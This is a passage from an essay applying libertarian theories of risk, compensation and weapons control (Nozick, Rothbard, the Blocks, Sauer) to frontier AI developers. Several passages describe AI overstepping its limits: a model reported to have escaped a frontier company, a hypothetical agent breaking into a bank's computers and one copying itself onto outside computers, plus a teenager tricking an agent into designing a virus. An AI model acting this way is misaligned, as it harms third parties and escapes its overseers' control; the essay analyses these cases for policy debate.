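In Nozick's view, people do not have to compensate everyone they stop. If a man plays Russian roulette on you, you may stop him without compensating him for his lost amusement. If a manufacturer wants to use a very dangerous but efficient process, the neighbours may stop him without compensating him for his lost profit. Nozick first suggested that these cases differ from driving because nearly everybody drives, while hardly anyone plays Russian roulette or runs such a factory. But he realised that this depends on how the act is described. Playing Russian roulette can also be described as having fun, and running the factory as earning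 a living, and nearly everyone does those things.

Nozick therefore compared the person's position under the ban with the normal situation. The epileptic is worse off than most people if he can't drive. The manufacturer loses his most profitable option, but he can still make a living in other ways, so he is not disadvantaged in this sense. If the dangerous process were his only way to earn a living, Nozick thought he might deserve compensation. Even then, the neighbours would owe him only enough to remove the disadvantage, which could be far less than the profits he gave up.

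Nozick argued that the neighbours do not have to buy the manufacturer's agreement, although they would have to if they wanted his land, because buying safety from the person who endangers you is not an ordinary purchase. Buying bread leaves you better off than if the baker did not exist, but paying a manufacturer not to endanger you leaves you no better off than if he had never existed. Nozick compared this payment to blackmail and protection rackets, in which the victim also pays for relief from a threat that the seller has created.

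A company that trains frontier models is much more like the manufacturer than the epileptic. Training such a model is not a normal part of most people's lives, and a company forbidden to do it could still sell its existing models or write other software. Its engineers could find other jobs. If the risk justified a ban, the public would not have to compensate the shareholders for what the next model might have earned, and the company could not demand payment for leaving it unbuilt.

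A broader ban, such as a rule against running any large program on a personal computer, would change the comparison because it would interfere with something many people do and some might depend on for their work. If a disabled person relied on a model to communicate, losing it could leave her worse off than most people, as the driving ban leaves the epileptic. On Nozick's principle, she would have a claim to compensation or a substitute, even if the company that made the model had none.

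But the principle of compensation does not specify when a risk is serious enough to forbid. Nozick assumed that the factory was too dangerous. Someone who thinks frontier AI is about as dangerous as an ordinary factory can accept everything he wrote about compensation and still oppose a ban.

### The paralysis problem

Other philosophers have asked whether a theory of rights can deal with risk at all. In *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, Railton (1985) applied the property rights that libertarians take from John Locke to the problem of pollution. He argued that these rights "present a different face" from the laissez-faire policies usually associated with them. If my body is my property, your smoke trespasses on it however much your factory benefits everyone else.

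Sobel uses the example of a pollutant from cars, lawnmowers and toaster factories that makes people itch once a year. If every trace of it on someone's skin violates a powerful right, respecting that right would shut down much of the world's economy. This *paralysis problem* also applies to risks, because almost anything one person does slightly endangers somebody else. Sobel thinks Nozick avoids it only by letting people cross boundaries if they pay compensation, which gives up the idea that you may keep others off your property simply because it is yours. Eric Mack had made a similar complaint, that a boundary then protects only a person's level of well-being.

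Mack's remedy, "elbow room", is a good defence of motorists and people who light fires. It is a weaker defence of frontier AI, since people could live without the next model. But people could also live without aeroplanes, and few libertarians would ban those, so Mack needs to explain how much more than bare survival elbow room includes.

Natural Rights Libertarian, a blog that defends Nozick, answers a version of the objection from the philosopher Matt Zwolinski, who asked why a nickel's worth of pollution was any better than stealing a nickel. The blog replies that everyone in a community shares the benefits and burdens of a fair rule about smog, whereas a man who dumps rubbish on his neighbour's land takes all the benefit and leaves the neighbour all the burden. AI falls somewhere between these two cases. Many people who bear the risk also use the models, but a farmer who has never used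 one could die in the same catastrophe, and he probably had no say in the rules.

One way to avoid paralysis is to hold that only risks above some threshold violate rights. McKerlie (1986), in *Rights and Risk*, thought Nozick's original argument about thresholds could be answered but a deeper problem remained, because a theory of rights tests an act against each individual's claims separately. Suppose a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, where it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of harming his only neighbour, or in a river, where it has a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people. If the threshold lies between these two figures, only dumping it in the pond violates anyone's rights. Yet if the risks to the million people are independent, dumping it in the river has a nearly two-in-three chance of harming somebody.

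The hypothetical AI developer resembles the man at the river. No individual faces more than a 1-in-10-million chance of death, so a threshold higher than that would allow the developer to go ahead, even though the risk amounts to 800 expected deaths. The threshold would also treat a near-certainty of about 800 scattered deaths the same as a 1-in-10-million chance of extinction, because each person's risk is the same in both cases.

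McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, accepts that we have a right against every risk, however small, but denies that rights are absolute. If you urgently need a drug to save your life, you may take some from a neighbour who is on holiday, though you owe him compensation. Similarly, a modest benefit can justify imposing a small risk, but a larger risk needs a much larger benefit, and no benefit could normally justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation. On this view, the developer infringes the rights of everyone on Earth but may be allowed to proceed if the model does enough good.

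A strict follower of Nozick would dislike this weighing of benefits against rights. McCarthy also has to explain what we owe one another for countless trivial risks. If every infringement creates a duty to compensate, anyone who makes toast owes his neighbours something for the tiny chance of a fire, and administering all these debts would bring back the paralysis.

### Normal and abnormal risks

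Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, thinks thresholds and trade-offs both go wrong because they measure risk only by probability. He imagines a man who puts one bullet in one of 100,000 revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder and fires it at a sleeping neighbour. If each revolver has six chambers, the neighbour has a 1-in-600,000 chance of dying. Adding more revolvers could make this safer for the neighbour than someone next door making toast. But you could still use force to stop the man with the revolver, though not to stop someone making toast.

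Nozick tried to explain such differences by saying that Russian roulette is neither valuable nor a normal part of people's lives. Smith replies that making toast would be just as innocent if hardly anyone owned a toaster, and that Russian roulette would be no better if it became a cherished custom. McCarthy suggested that the person's intention might make the difference. Smith answers with the example of a man with a broken toaster who agrees to play low-risk Russian roulette on his neighbour in return for toast. He wants only the toast, but that gives him no more right to pull the trigger. By the same reasoning, an AI developer cannot excuse a risk merely by saying that it only wants to cure diseases.

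Smith himself proposes that we have a right against *normic* risk, which is lower the more abnormal the harm would be, where an abnormal harm is one that would need some special explanation. If the neighbour were shot, no special explanation would be needed, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and happened to be in that one. If a toaster burned down the house next door, people would look for faulty wiring, a gas leak or a reason why nobody had raised the alarm. The revolver therefore imposes a high normic risk however many revolvers there are, and the toaster imposes a low one.

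The verdict on frontier AI developers depends on how a catastrophe would come about. If it would take sabotage and the failure of several well-tested safeguards, the developer is like the man making toast. If the developer understands its system so poorly that a disaster would need no more explanation than a safe outcome, the developer is like the man with the revolvers, even if the probability of disaster is low. People who fear loss of control usually describe it in the second way, and their critics in the first. Misuse is harder to classify, because the harm also depends on another person deciding to do wrong.

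Smith's account is attractive because it connects risk with responsibility. A man who makes toast is not fully responsible for a fire that also needed a gas leak. But the account can permit very dangerous acts. Smith changes the river example so that fences and laws keep people away from the water, and only someone who broke the rules would be harmed. On his view, dumping the chemical there might violate no one's rights, even if the chance of somebody getting hurt is still nearly two in three. An AI developer could use the same argument to defend a model that will probably kill somebody, as long as each death would need an unusual chain of events. Smith allows that a right against high probabilities of harm might exist alongside the right against normic risk, and anyone who applies his theory to AI probably needs both.

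### Rothbard's demand for proof

Murray Rothbard would let people use force only against an overt act of aggression. In his 1982 article *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, he begins by arguing that because law enforces its prohibitions with violence, it should leave alone many kinds of bad behaviour, such as ingratitude and most lies. In 1970 he had wanted courts to stop anyone from putting pollutants into the air. By 1982 he still believed that people had a right not to suffer pollution, but he made that right very hard to enforce.

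According to Econlib, the victim of an invisible pollutant must prove that it did actual harm and, beyond a reasonable doubt, that this particular defendant caused it. He can't hold anyone liable for what somebody else did. The economist Bryan Caplan objects on his blog Bet On It that if a million people pollute at the same time, nobody can prove who caused which injury, so they can all continue polluting.

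Rothbard's rule gives the hypothetical developer almost complete freedom until something goes wrong. A company that trains a model on its own computers does not invade anyone's property. Neither evidence of a 1-in-10-million chance that the model will kill people nor evidence of a 1-in-10 chance is proof that it will. If the model did kill several hundred people, their families could sue but would have to trace each death to the company.

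Rothbard's rule forbids some small risks. He could presumably stop the man with 100,000 revolvers, because aiming a gun at a sleeping neighbour is already an overt threat. He could not easily stop Nozick's dangerous factory before it had an accident. But his rule protects developers from officials who would close a harmless laboratory based on a guess, which is the danger the LessWrong reader saw in apocalypse insurance.

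Sauer shared the worry about needless interference but thought libertarians had paid too little attention to uncertainty. He described a farm that sits above the region's drinking water. Its new owner brings in truckloads of drums marked "toxic", puts up "No Trespassing" signs, keeps guard dogs, and politely refuses to answer questions. The neighbours can't prove that anything is leaking, or even that the drums contain poison, but Sauer thought they might reasonably demand an explanation.

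He proposed that they first have to persuade a judge that their concern was reasonable, and pay for the hearing if they failed. If they succeeded, the owner would have to show that the risk was low and also pay both sides' reasonable costs. A company with a new technology could prepare for this by commissioning independent studies, getting a good rating from an insurer or starting on a small scale in a remote place.

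A remote site would do little to contain an AI system that could copy itself over the internet, but the other steps apply fairly well to AI. An AI developer knows more about its model's training and tests than the people it might endanger do, so those people would struggle to meet Rothbard's standard even if the danger were real. Under Sauer's procedure, they would need only reasonable grounds for concern, and the developer would then have to produce its evidence.

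## Harm by other people's misuse and harm by the AI itself

Nozick's dangerous factory threatens its neighbours even if everyone else behaves well. A frontier model might instead cause a catastrophe because a criminal used it in an attack, and the developer could then say that the criminal did the killing. In chapter 6 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick discussed how much it matters that a harm depends on a later wrong decision, when he asked when one country may attack another first.

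### Arming and attacking

Most people think a country may strike first if its neighbour is about to attack, but not merely because the neighbour is building up its army and might attack some day. Nozick denied that the difference lies in the probability of an attack. Suppose neutral experts think there is a 5 per cent chance that the neighbour will attack with its growing army within ten years. Now suppose the neighbour has instead started the countdown on a device that has a 5 per cent chance of conquering the country and will otherwise do nothing. Nozick thought the country could attack to stop the device but not to stop the army.

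The army will do no harm unless the neighbour's leaders later decide to invade, whereas the device can do harm without a new decision. Nozick concluded that people may not prohibit an act that would cause harm only if the agent later made a major decision to do wrong, but that they may prohibit it if the agent is already planning the wrong and the act is a step towards it. He also concluded that they may prohibit an act that can cause harm without any further wrong decision, if the harm is probable enough.

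He described stricter and weaker versions of this principle. Suppose a man murders his business partner by buying arsenic, stirring it into some coffee and serving it. From strictest to weakest, the versions are:

1. People may prohibit only passing the last clear point at which the final wrong decision can be reversed. They have to wait until the man is about to lose his last chance to take back the cup.
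2. People may prohibit only the last wrong decision needed for the harm. They may step in when he decides to serve the coffee.
3. People may prohibit any wrong decision and the acts that follow from it, along with dangerous acts that need no further wrong decision. They may stop him from buying the arsenic, because he is buying it for the murder.

Even the weakest version protects a man who buys arsenic to kill rats, although keeping it at home might make him more likely to poison someone one day. Nozick did not choose between the versions, because any of them was enough for his argument that people may not stop others from joining a rival protection agency. He also left out the deeper theory that would explain why a further decision matters so much.

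### The plans of bank alarms

Nozick was mainly thinking about an agent's own later decisions, but he noticed that his principle, as worded, would also protect people who make it easier for others to commit crimes. His example was publishing the plans of banks' alarm systems, which does no harm unless a reader decides to rob a bank.

He was less sure about an act whose only possible purpose is to help a criminal, though he wondered whether an eccentric might always have some innocent reason for it. He left that question open, so a libertarian can't cite him as having shown that the state must leave accomplices alone.

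Nozick rejected the argument that a man who persuades someone to commit murder bears no responsibility because the killer bears all of it. He replied that responsibility is not a bucket that empties as people take their shares. If a lone attacker would get ten years in prison for a beating, two men who carry it out together may each get ten years rather than five.

Nozick shows that a criminal's guilt doesn't automatically clear the AI company, but not that the company did anything wrong. He was discussing people who try to get others to do wrong, and most AI companies would rather have no criminals among their customers.

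### Releasing, training and selling

Suppose a company releases a general-purpose model that criminals could use to write malicious software. The release resembles publishing the alarm plans, except that the model has many more innocent uses. The release would be harmless if no user chose to misuse the model, so Nozick's principle, as he worded it, protects the company.

On Nozick's view, even a high probability that users will misuse a model doesn't make their future decisions something the company has already done. This is hard to accept when a model has many users. If 100 million people use it, and one in 10 million would use it to attempt a mass killing, the company should expect about ten attempts. If the users act independently, the chance that nobody tries is less than 1 in 20,000.

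The principle also doesn't account for how much of the crime the product carries out. A burglar who has the alarm plans must still get into the bank and open the safe, whereas a criminal with a capable AI agent might only have to type an instruction.

Nozick considered the objection that if people must wait until someone decides to do wrong, they may by then be too weak to resist. He thought it "not absurd" to make them wait anyway, provided there were good reasons for the earlier acts and those acts did not commit anyone to a later wrong. He was writing about a protection agency that might become aggressive as it grew. His answer is much less convincing if waiting lets a murderer release an engineered virus.

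Suppose a company trains a model that might copy itself onto outside computers and damage them, though nobody wants it to. This case is closer to the device with the countdown. If the model could do the damage without any further human wrongdoing, people may stop the training, provided the risk is high enough. Nozick's principle doesn't specify how high, so his followers still need the theory of risk that he failed to find.

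The company might object that a model in training is harmless until somebody decides to release it. That is a good objection if the company can keep the model isolated. But Ramakrishnan (2026) points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that developers also use their most powerful models inside their own firms, mainly to speed up AI research. He reports that one such model has already escaped from a frontier AI company and caused mischief outside it. If a model can escape before its release, the developer can't rely on the release decision as a safeguard.

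Finally, suppose a company discovers that a customer plans to poison a city's water supply but keeps selling him an AI service that helps with the plan. The customer still has to carry it out, so the two stricter versions of Nozick's principle permit people to stop only him. The weakest version probably permits them to stop the company too, because knowingly helping him is a wrong decision. The company can't defend this sale by pointing to its other customers' innocent purposes, since it knows what this customer wants. Its guilt would justify forcing it to cut him off, but not taking the model away from everyone else.

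### How courts treat a later crime

Courts face a similar problem when someone carelessly makes a crime possible and the victim sues both that person and the criminal. If the crime relieves the careless person of liability, lawyers call it a *superseding cause*.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, treats carelessness that enables a crime much like any other carelessness: the careless person can be liable if the risk of such a crime was part of what made his conduct careless. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) argue in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* that courts usually do not decide such cases this way. An American appeals court dismissed a claim against fertiliser manufacturers by the owner of buildings damaged in a terrorist bombing, even though a manufacturer may know that terrorists can turn its product into a bomb. Courts have also rejected claims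 by shooting victims that manufacturers marketed guns carelessly.

Goldberg and Zipursky think courts usually have a narrower reason when they do hold the earlier party liable. For example, a speeding driver crashes and leaves her car sticking out into the road. A minute later, a second careless driver hits the car and bounces into a pedestrian. The first driver is also liable, because her speeding endangered people whether or not anybody else drove badly. This reasoning is close to Nozick's distinction. A developer who trains a model it can't control resembles the speeding driver more than the fertiliser manufacturer.

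Courts also treat someone who knowingly gives a criminal substantial help as a wrongdoer, which would cover the company that continues to serve the poisoner. And they may hold a car owner liable for lending his car to someone he knows is an incompetent driver. Goldberg and Zipursky trace this rule to the owner's continuing control over the car. Most states that have considered the question do not apply the rule to someone who sells the car or gives it away.

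A company that runs a model on its own computers is like someone who lends a car, because it can cut off a dangerous user, while a company that publishes the model's weights is like someone who gives the car away. The analogy would give more protection from liability to the company that can no longer stop anyone, which makes it a poor guide to reducing danger. Goldberg and Zipursky were not writing about AI, and they asked only whom a victim may sue, taking no position on whether the state should use safety regulations to prevent such crimes.

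Some courts are stricter with the earlier party. Justia's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense*, a standard instruction for California juries, cites a decision that a negligent defendant remains liable if the later act was reasonably foreseeable. It also cites a narrower ruling, under which both the particular hazard and the class of people it endangered must have been foreseeable. An AI company whose own tests showed that its model could help someone make nerve gas would struggle to argue that a nerve gas attack was unforeseeable, but it could still dispute whether the victims belonged to a foreseeable class.

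Ramakrishnan looks for a position between these extremes. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. He thinks it would be implausible to hold the developer liable merely because its model helped a thief. But he also finds it indefensible to say developers should never be liable for misuse. He would ask whether the developer took reasonable care, for example by monitoring for signs that a user was dangerous.

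A strict follower of Nozick might reply that it isn't careless to supply a product that is safe when honest people use it. Ramakrishnan would answer that reasonable care includes guarding against foreseeable crimes. This is probably their main disagreement, and they can't settle it by finding out how often criminals use AI.

If a model does something that would clearly be a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it, Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer that the developer was negligent without further evidence. Like Nozick's principle, his approach makes it easier to act against a developer over a model's own behaviour than over a customer's crime.

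### Does an AI make a further decision?

A developer could challenge this difference by arguing that the AI made the further decision. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to raise money for a charity, and the agent considers several plans, then breaks into a bank's computers. The user did nothing wrong, and the developer never told the agent to steal. If the agent's choice counts as a new wrong decision, the developer more closely resembles the person who published the alarm plans.

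*The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, reports that some people have made a similar argument about liability. They suggest that an AI system that learns from experience may behave so unpredictably that courts could treat its behaviour as a superseding cause. That would be a strange rule, because the less a developer could predict its system's behaviour, the better its defence would be.

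Nozick addressed a similar question when he discussed locking people up to prevent crimes they had not yet committed. His principle ruled this out if the crime depended on a decision the person had not made. But he thought restraint might be legitimate for people we view as unable to make such a decision, and as "mechanisms now set into operation". If an AI system is a mechanism in this sense, its developer has already set the danger in motion, but if the system makes decisions, the developer can argue that it is like a parent whose child might become a murderer.

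Ramakrishnan accepts that an AI agent, conscious or not, can have intentions in the relevant sense if it pursues ends in the service of its goals. He still thinks courts should judge the developer by its own conduct, and ask whether it was reasonable to release a model that might behave that way. A follower of Nozick could say much the same, since an AI's share of responsibility need not reduce the developer's.

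The comparison with a parent is also weak. Parents have limited influence over a child's character, but a developer chooses the training that gives a model its tendencies and can test the model before letting it act. Nozick's test is to imagine that nobody will make the further wrong decision. For misuse, this means imagining a world without criminals, whom the developer did not create, but for loss of control it means imagining that the model will always behave well, which the developer has failed to ensure.

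### Which danger justifies more?

If an AI's own action does not count as a further decision, Nozick's principle makes it easier to justify prohibiting loss of control than misuse. Dean Ball takes nearly the opposite position in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, published in May 2026. He wants the state to deal with catastrophic misuse, but doubts that an AI would itself want to kill or enslave humanity.

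Nozick asks which dangerous acts people may prohibit, while Ball also judges which dangers are real. Someone who thinks loss of control is extremely unlikely can accept Nozick's principle and still see no reason to stop AI companies from training models. Ball's order is defensible if he is right about the facts.

Ball's categories omit accidents in which nobody misuses the AI and the AI isn't trying to enslave anyone. For example, an AI agent could shut down a hospital network while pursuing a harmless goal that its user gave it. The escape that Ramakrishnan describes shows that a model can cause trouble outside a company without a malicious user, though it is weak evidence that a model could cause human extinction. Ball could add such accidents to the dangers he wants the state to manage without changing his mind about extinction.

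Ball also needs a reason to restrict developers because of crimes other people will commit. His appeal to national defence justifies force against an attacker, but it does not by itself show that the state may restrict a company that is attacking nobody. A classical liberal of Friedman's kind can weigh harm to third parties no matter who directly causes it. A strict follower of Nozick could let the state restrict only developers who knowingly help criminals, and perhaps those who sell products with no innocent use.

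There is a practical argument for Nozick's order, although he didn't make it. The police can pursue criminals who misuse a model while everyone else continues to use it, but if the danger comes from the model itself, there may be no criminal to deter, and stopping the developer may be the only way to prevent the harm. This argument is persuasive for fraud and most cyberattacks, but much weaker for an attacker who starts a pandemic and expects to die in it.

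## Private weapons of mass destruction and the comparison with frontier AI

Barring an accident, a man who keeps a nuclear bomb in his basement will harm no one unless he decides to use it, so Nozick's principle about further wrong decisions seems to protect him. Few libertarians want that result, and some have argued that a minimal state, or anybody, may take the bomb away before he uses it. If they are right, the same argument might apply to a sufficiently dangerous AI model.

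### When owning a weapon becomes a threat

Block and Block (2000), in *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control*, begin with the non-aggression principle, the rule that nobody may use or threaten force against other people or their property except in defence. They argue that merely owning a gun does not break this rule, even though guns are potentially dangerous, as are cars, scissors and a boxer's arms. Waving a pistol at someone is a threat, but keeping it in a drawer or walking past with it in a holster is not.

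The Blocks argue that a weapon is legitimate if someone could use it purely for defence. This is their reply to the objection that a right to own pistols seems to extend to machine guns, tanks and eventually nuclear bombs. A bazooka passes the test because its owner can aim it at his attackers and hit nobody else. A weapon doesn't have to be perfectly accurate, since none is, but a missile that landed in random places would fail. A nuclear bomb in a city also fails, because it would kill innocent people whoever its owner meant to hit. The Blocks conclude that the law may forbid people to possess one.

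The argument goes back to the Cold War. *War, Peace, and the State* (Rothbard, 1963) argues that people may use violence against an aggressor but never against bystanders. If Smith steals from Jones, Jones may chase him but may not fire a machine gun into a crowd to stop him. A rifleman can pick out the guilty, whereas nuclear and germ weapons kill indiscriminately. Rothbard allowed one very rare exception, for a vast area inhabited entirely by criminals. Otherwise he thought even threatening to use such weapons was a crime, and that "their very existence must be condemned".

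Even if nobody could use the bomb rightly, its owner might never use it. The Blocks imagine an artist who wants a live bomb only to contemplate it. They would let him have the empty casing, but if he insists on a live bomb, they think his neighbours' view of it should count for more than his. Suppose an actor rehearsing a part runs at you with a rubber knife, shouting "Kill!", and you shoot him. You are not a murderer, because any reasonable person would have thought he was attacking you. The Blocks think a reasonable person would also see a live bomb among millions of people as a weapon, whatever the artist says. In their view, this satisfies even Rothbard's later demand for proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

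*Dad's Nuke* (Farrell, 2004), a Crooked Timber blog post, asked anarchist libertarians whether individuals should be able to own nuclear weapons. One of them, Nicholas Weininger, argued that owning such a bomb is equivalent to brandishing it at everyone in the blast radius, though he wasn't sure he accepted this argument. Farrell objected that armies can aim small battlefield nuclear weapons, and that people can use pistols to attack as well as to defend. Weininger replied that a pistol is acceptable because someone *could* defend himself with it without hurting bystanders, and that at least some nuclear weapons fail this test.

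### Crowds, doomsday devices and loose parts

Whether someone can confine a weapon's effects depends on who lives nearby. The Blocks therefore propose stricter limits on the power of privately owned weapons in more densely populated places. In a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre, a bomb that destroys one square kilometre would hit 10,000 people. In a desert with one person per ten square kilometres, a bomb that destroys 100 square kilometres would hit about ten.

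The Blocks doubt that anyone could justify keeping an atom bomb with fallout even in the Sahara, because even ten innocent victims would be too many. They might allow a "clean" bomb there, or a large amount of TNT. They would let each of 1,000 people spread evenly across Jupiter keep an atom bomb in the basement, but would ban even pistols in a world as crowded as a packed phone booth.

The Blocks also consider a "doomsday" device that could blow up the planet. They count keeping one on Earth as an offence in itself, because nobody could confine its effects to the guilty, but they would allow it in the vastness of space. They accept that a hydrogen bomb could be used defensively against an approaching meteor, but they think its owner would need a rocket to launch it, which would cost billions of dollars and so keep most people from having one.

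The Blocks are less confident about bomb parts. Suppose a bomb is complete except for its trigger, which might be a mile away, 100 yards, ten feet or a millimetre. If the parts are almost touching, a sneeze might set the bomb off, but a determined killer could easily cover even a mile. A law against everything that might go into a bomb would forbid people to stockpile copper and zinc, which the Blocks call absurd. They admit that there is "no real solution" and fall back on context and the opinion of a reasonable person.

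This is a sensible answer, but it leaves a great deal to whoever decides what is reasonable. It also means that a libertarian cannot dismiss a rule about dangerous AI merely because it has to draw a somewhat arbitrary line, since the law against private atom bombs has to draw one too.

### Would a society without a state need the bomb?

Not all anarcho-capitalists want to ban nuclear weapons. In *Minimum Deterrence as a Vulnerability in the Market Provision of National Defense*, Newhard (2017) argues that private defence agencies would need them because states would inevitably invade a stateless territory. The defenders might be unable to buy precision weapons, but even 1940s atomic technology would help make up for this. He recommends weapons that can reach deep into enemy territory, because using the bomb at home would harm the agencies' own customers.

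Newhard accepts that this is incompatible with the non-aggression principle. He advises anarchists to apply the principle strictly among themselves but not to outsiders, so that they can threaten enemy cities and, if necessary, strike first. He expects this to save lives on both sides, because a frightening enough threat would prevent the war.

Murphy (2017), in *Libertarian Law and Military Defense*, replies that nobody could suspend the principle for foreigners alone. In an anarchist society the law would come from many independent judges deciding individual cases. If judges could set aside the rights of foreigners for practical reasons, they could also let a defence agency threaten to kill a terrorist's family unless he disarmed his bombs. A strike on a foreign city would also kill infants and visiting anarchists, so it would break even Newhard's narrower rule. Murphy also fears that agencies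 with nuclear weapons might turn them on their own customers.

Murphy also disputes Newhard's strategy. Putting Soviet missiles in Cuba did not make the United States less likely to attack, and the two countries came close to nuclear war. Only nine of the world's 196 countries had nuclear weapons when he wrote, and most of the others had avoided invasion. This is a fair reply to the claim that every free society needs the bomb, though some of those countries had allies with nuclear weapons.

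Writers on the Mises Institute's website have continued the argument. Mises Wire's *The Economics of Nuclear Weapons* describes the bomb as a cheap and reliable defence for small countries. The French economist Bertrand Lemennicier had gone further in an essay that the institute lists as a chapter of *The Myth of National Defense*, arguing that the more countries had nuclear weapons, the more peaceful the world would be. Mises Wire's *Nuclear Weapons*, published early in Donald Trump's second term, attacks Lemennicier's essay and restates Rothbard's position. Lemennicier put the chance of anyone using the weapons below 0.45 per cent. The article replies that governments use them all the time, just as a robber uses a gun he never fires.

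Comparing possession to coercion works well for a government that announces its arsenal, but a man with a secret bomb in his basement coerces nobody. The comparison also fails for an AI company, which does not usually threaten to release a dangerous model unless people obey it. Any case against the company must therefore rest on the harm the model might cause.

### Power stations, virus laboratories and AI models

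The Blocks apply their test only to weapons. They allow nuclear power stations and laboratories that keep deadly viruses, because these are not weapons, even though nobody could confine the effects of an explosion or an escaped virus. If the test applied to everything, they say, the law would have to ban aircraft, which sometimes crash on people who never agreed to the risk, and even baseball stadiums without roofs.

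This exemption seems to cover most frontier AI. A company that sells a model for writing software and answering questions has not built a weapon in any ordinary sense. A criminal can use the model as a weapon, but aircraft can be used that way too, as when Japanese pilots flew them into ships in the Second World War. The Blocks do not conclude from this that aircraft are weapons, and they would stop the attacker without interfering with the airline.

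However, the exemption is hard to justify. An escaped virus could kill more people than a bomb in a city, and neither group of victims would have agreed to the danger. The Blocks are right that a ban on everything dangerous would go too far, but it doesn't follow that anything that isn't a weapon is acceptable. The exemption covers a careless virus laboratory as well as a well-run one, and to tell them apart, a libertarian needs the theory of risk that Nozick could not find. The Blocks' argument therefore shows only that the rule against private bombs does not automatically apply to AI developers, not that they may be reckless.

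Murphy's approach to dangerous equipment suits AI better. He expects that in an anarchist society, insurers would look closely at any business whose stock could kill thousands of people. They might cover a nuclear power station with expert staff and excellent safety standards, but they would refuse twenty supposedly retired Navy SEALs who wanted to open a sarin-gas shop in the middle of town. An insurer only has to judge how much harm the equipment might do and how careful its owner is, whether or not the equipment counts as a weapon.

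The most common reason for rejecting the comparison with nuclear weapons is that AI is useful. The technology writer M.G. Siegler argues that a bomb exists only to destroy, or perhaps to deter, while AI has good uses as well as bad ones. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* argued in 2023 that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose device such as a computer or a pen will never do harm. It concludes that the only way to ensure nobody misuses a model is to deny people direct access to it, and warns that the effects of such a rule might be impossible to undo.

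The journalist Derek Thompson asked Jack Clark of Anthropic why private firms may build AI for profit if it is just like nuclear weapons, which American law does not let private companies build. Clark answered that AI is like a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once, and that society has to decide how to govern the factory and its products.

Clark's image of a factory that makes both scooters and atom bombs supports regulation more than he may have intended. The scooters wouldn't be a reason to leave the factory alone, but nobody would need to close it if its owner could shut down the bomb line and keep making scooters. Similarly, if an AI developer can reliably stop a model from helping with mass killing while leaving its other abilities intact, a libertarian has good reason to demand that and little reason to demand more. If the developer can't, the model's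 usefulness is still a reason to hesitate before banning it, but it no longer shows that the comparison with weapons of mass destruction is wrong.

### Aiming, copying and measuring

AI also does better than a nuclear bomb on the Blocks' test of defensive use, because someone can use a model to find and repair security holes in their own software without harming anybody. Ben Thompson argues in *Anthropic and Alignment*, published in his technology newsletter Stratechery, that the best defence against AI will be more AI, and concludes that publishing models openly is safer in the end than restricting them to a few companies. Newhard makes a similar argument for nuclear weapons, but a company can repair its software without threatening to destroy a city.

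This argument is less convincing for biology. In a hypothetical case from Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, an angry teenager tricks an AI agent into designing a lethal virus and ordering a sample from a laboratory. A second AI might help scientists design a vaccine, but people would still have to make and distribute it while the virus was spreading. The virus fails the Blocks' test because nobody can aim a contagious disease. The AI agent might still pass, since it could also do a great deal of harmless work.

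A model that nobody can control is more like the missile that lands at random. If an army deployed such a system to attack an enemy, the Blocks would have to condemn it. But a company that loses control of a model it built as a programming assistant has not built a weapon, so the exemption for power stations applies. Their theory is therefore least helpful on loss of control, the danger that many people fear most.

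The rule about population density does not transfer well to AI either. A bomb in the Sahara threatens few people because the rest of the world is far away, but a computer there with an internet connection can attack a hospital in Chicago as easily as one next door. A developer could build its data centre in an empty desert and still have everyone online within range, much as the owner of a doomsday device would.

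The Blocks argued that nuclear weapons would stay out of people's basements partly because they are expensive. Training a leading AI model is also expensive, but copying one costs little. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that people can fairly easily notice a country moving reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists across a border, and that intelligence agencies have only a few nuclear states to watch. It argues that similar restraint is difficult with AI models because they are digital.

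A state that wants to prevent copying therefore has to act before a model is published. Telling dangerous parts from ordinary goods is then even harder than with physical weapons, because models are made with computer chips, data and electricity, which are more ordinary than copper and zinc. A rule that treated every large collection of chips as an unfinished weapon would also apply to universities, film studios and weather forecasters.

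Finally, people know much less about what a new model can do than about what a bomb can do. An engineer can calculate roughly how large an area a bomb will destroy, and nobody doubts that a working hydrogen bomb in a city could kill a huge number of people. A Carnegie Endowment proposal for regulating frontier AI (2025) acknowledges considerable disagreement about how to identify and measure the risks, when they will arise and how to respond, and suggests that reducing this uncertainty is arguably the main task of regulation, at least for now.

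This uncertainty weakens the Blocks' appeal to the reasonable person, because reasonable people disagree about whether a given model is dangerous. Rothbard would do nothing in an unclear case, whereas Sauer's procedure would at least require the developer to show its test results.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for export controls on advanced AI chips, saying that selling them to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Within weeks, others were using the comparison against Anthropic.

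Anthropic supplied its model Claude to the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, under contracts that did not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 27 February to agree. It refused on 26 February, and on 3 March he formally designated Claude a supply-chain risk. Anthropic objected that the government had never before applied this label to an American company. It also pointed out that the department had called Claude a danger to national security, yet had threatened to compel the company's cooperation under the Defense Production Act, as if Claude were essential to national security.

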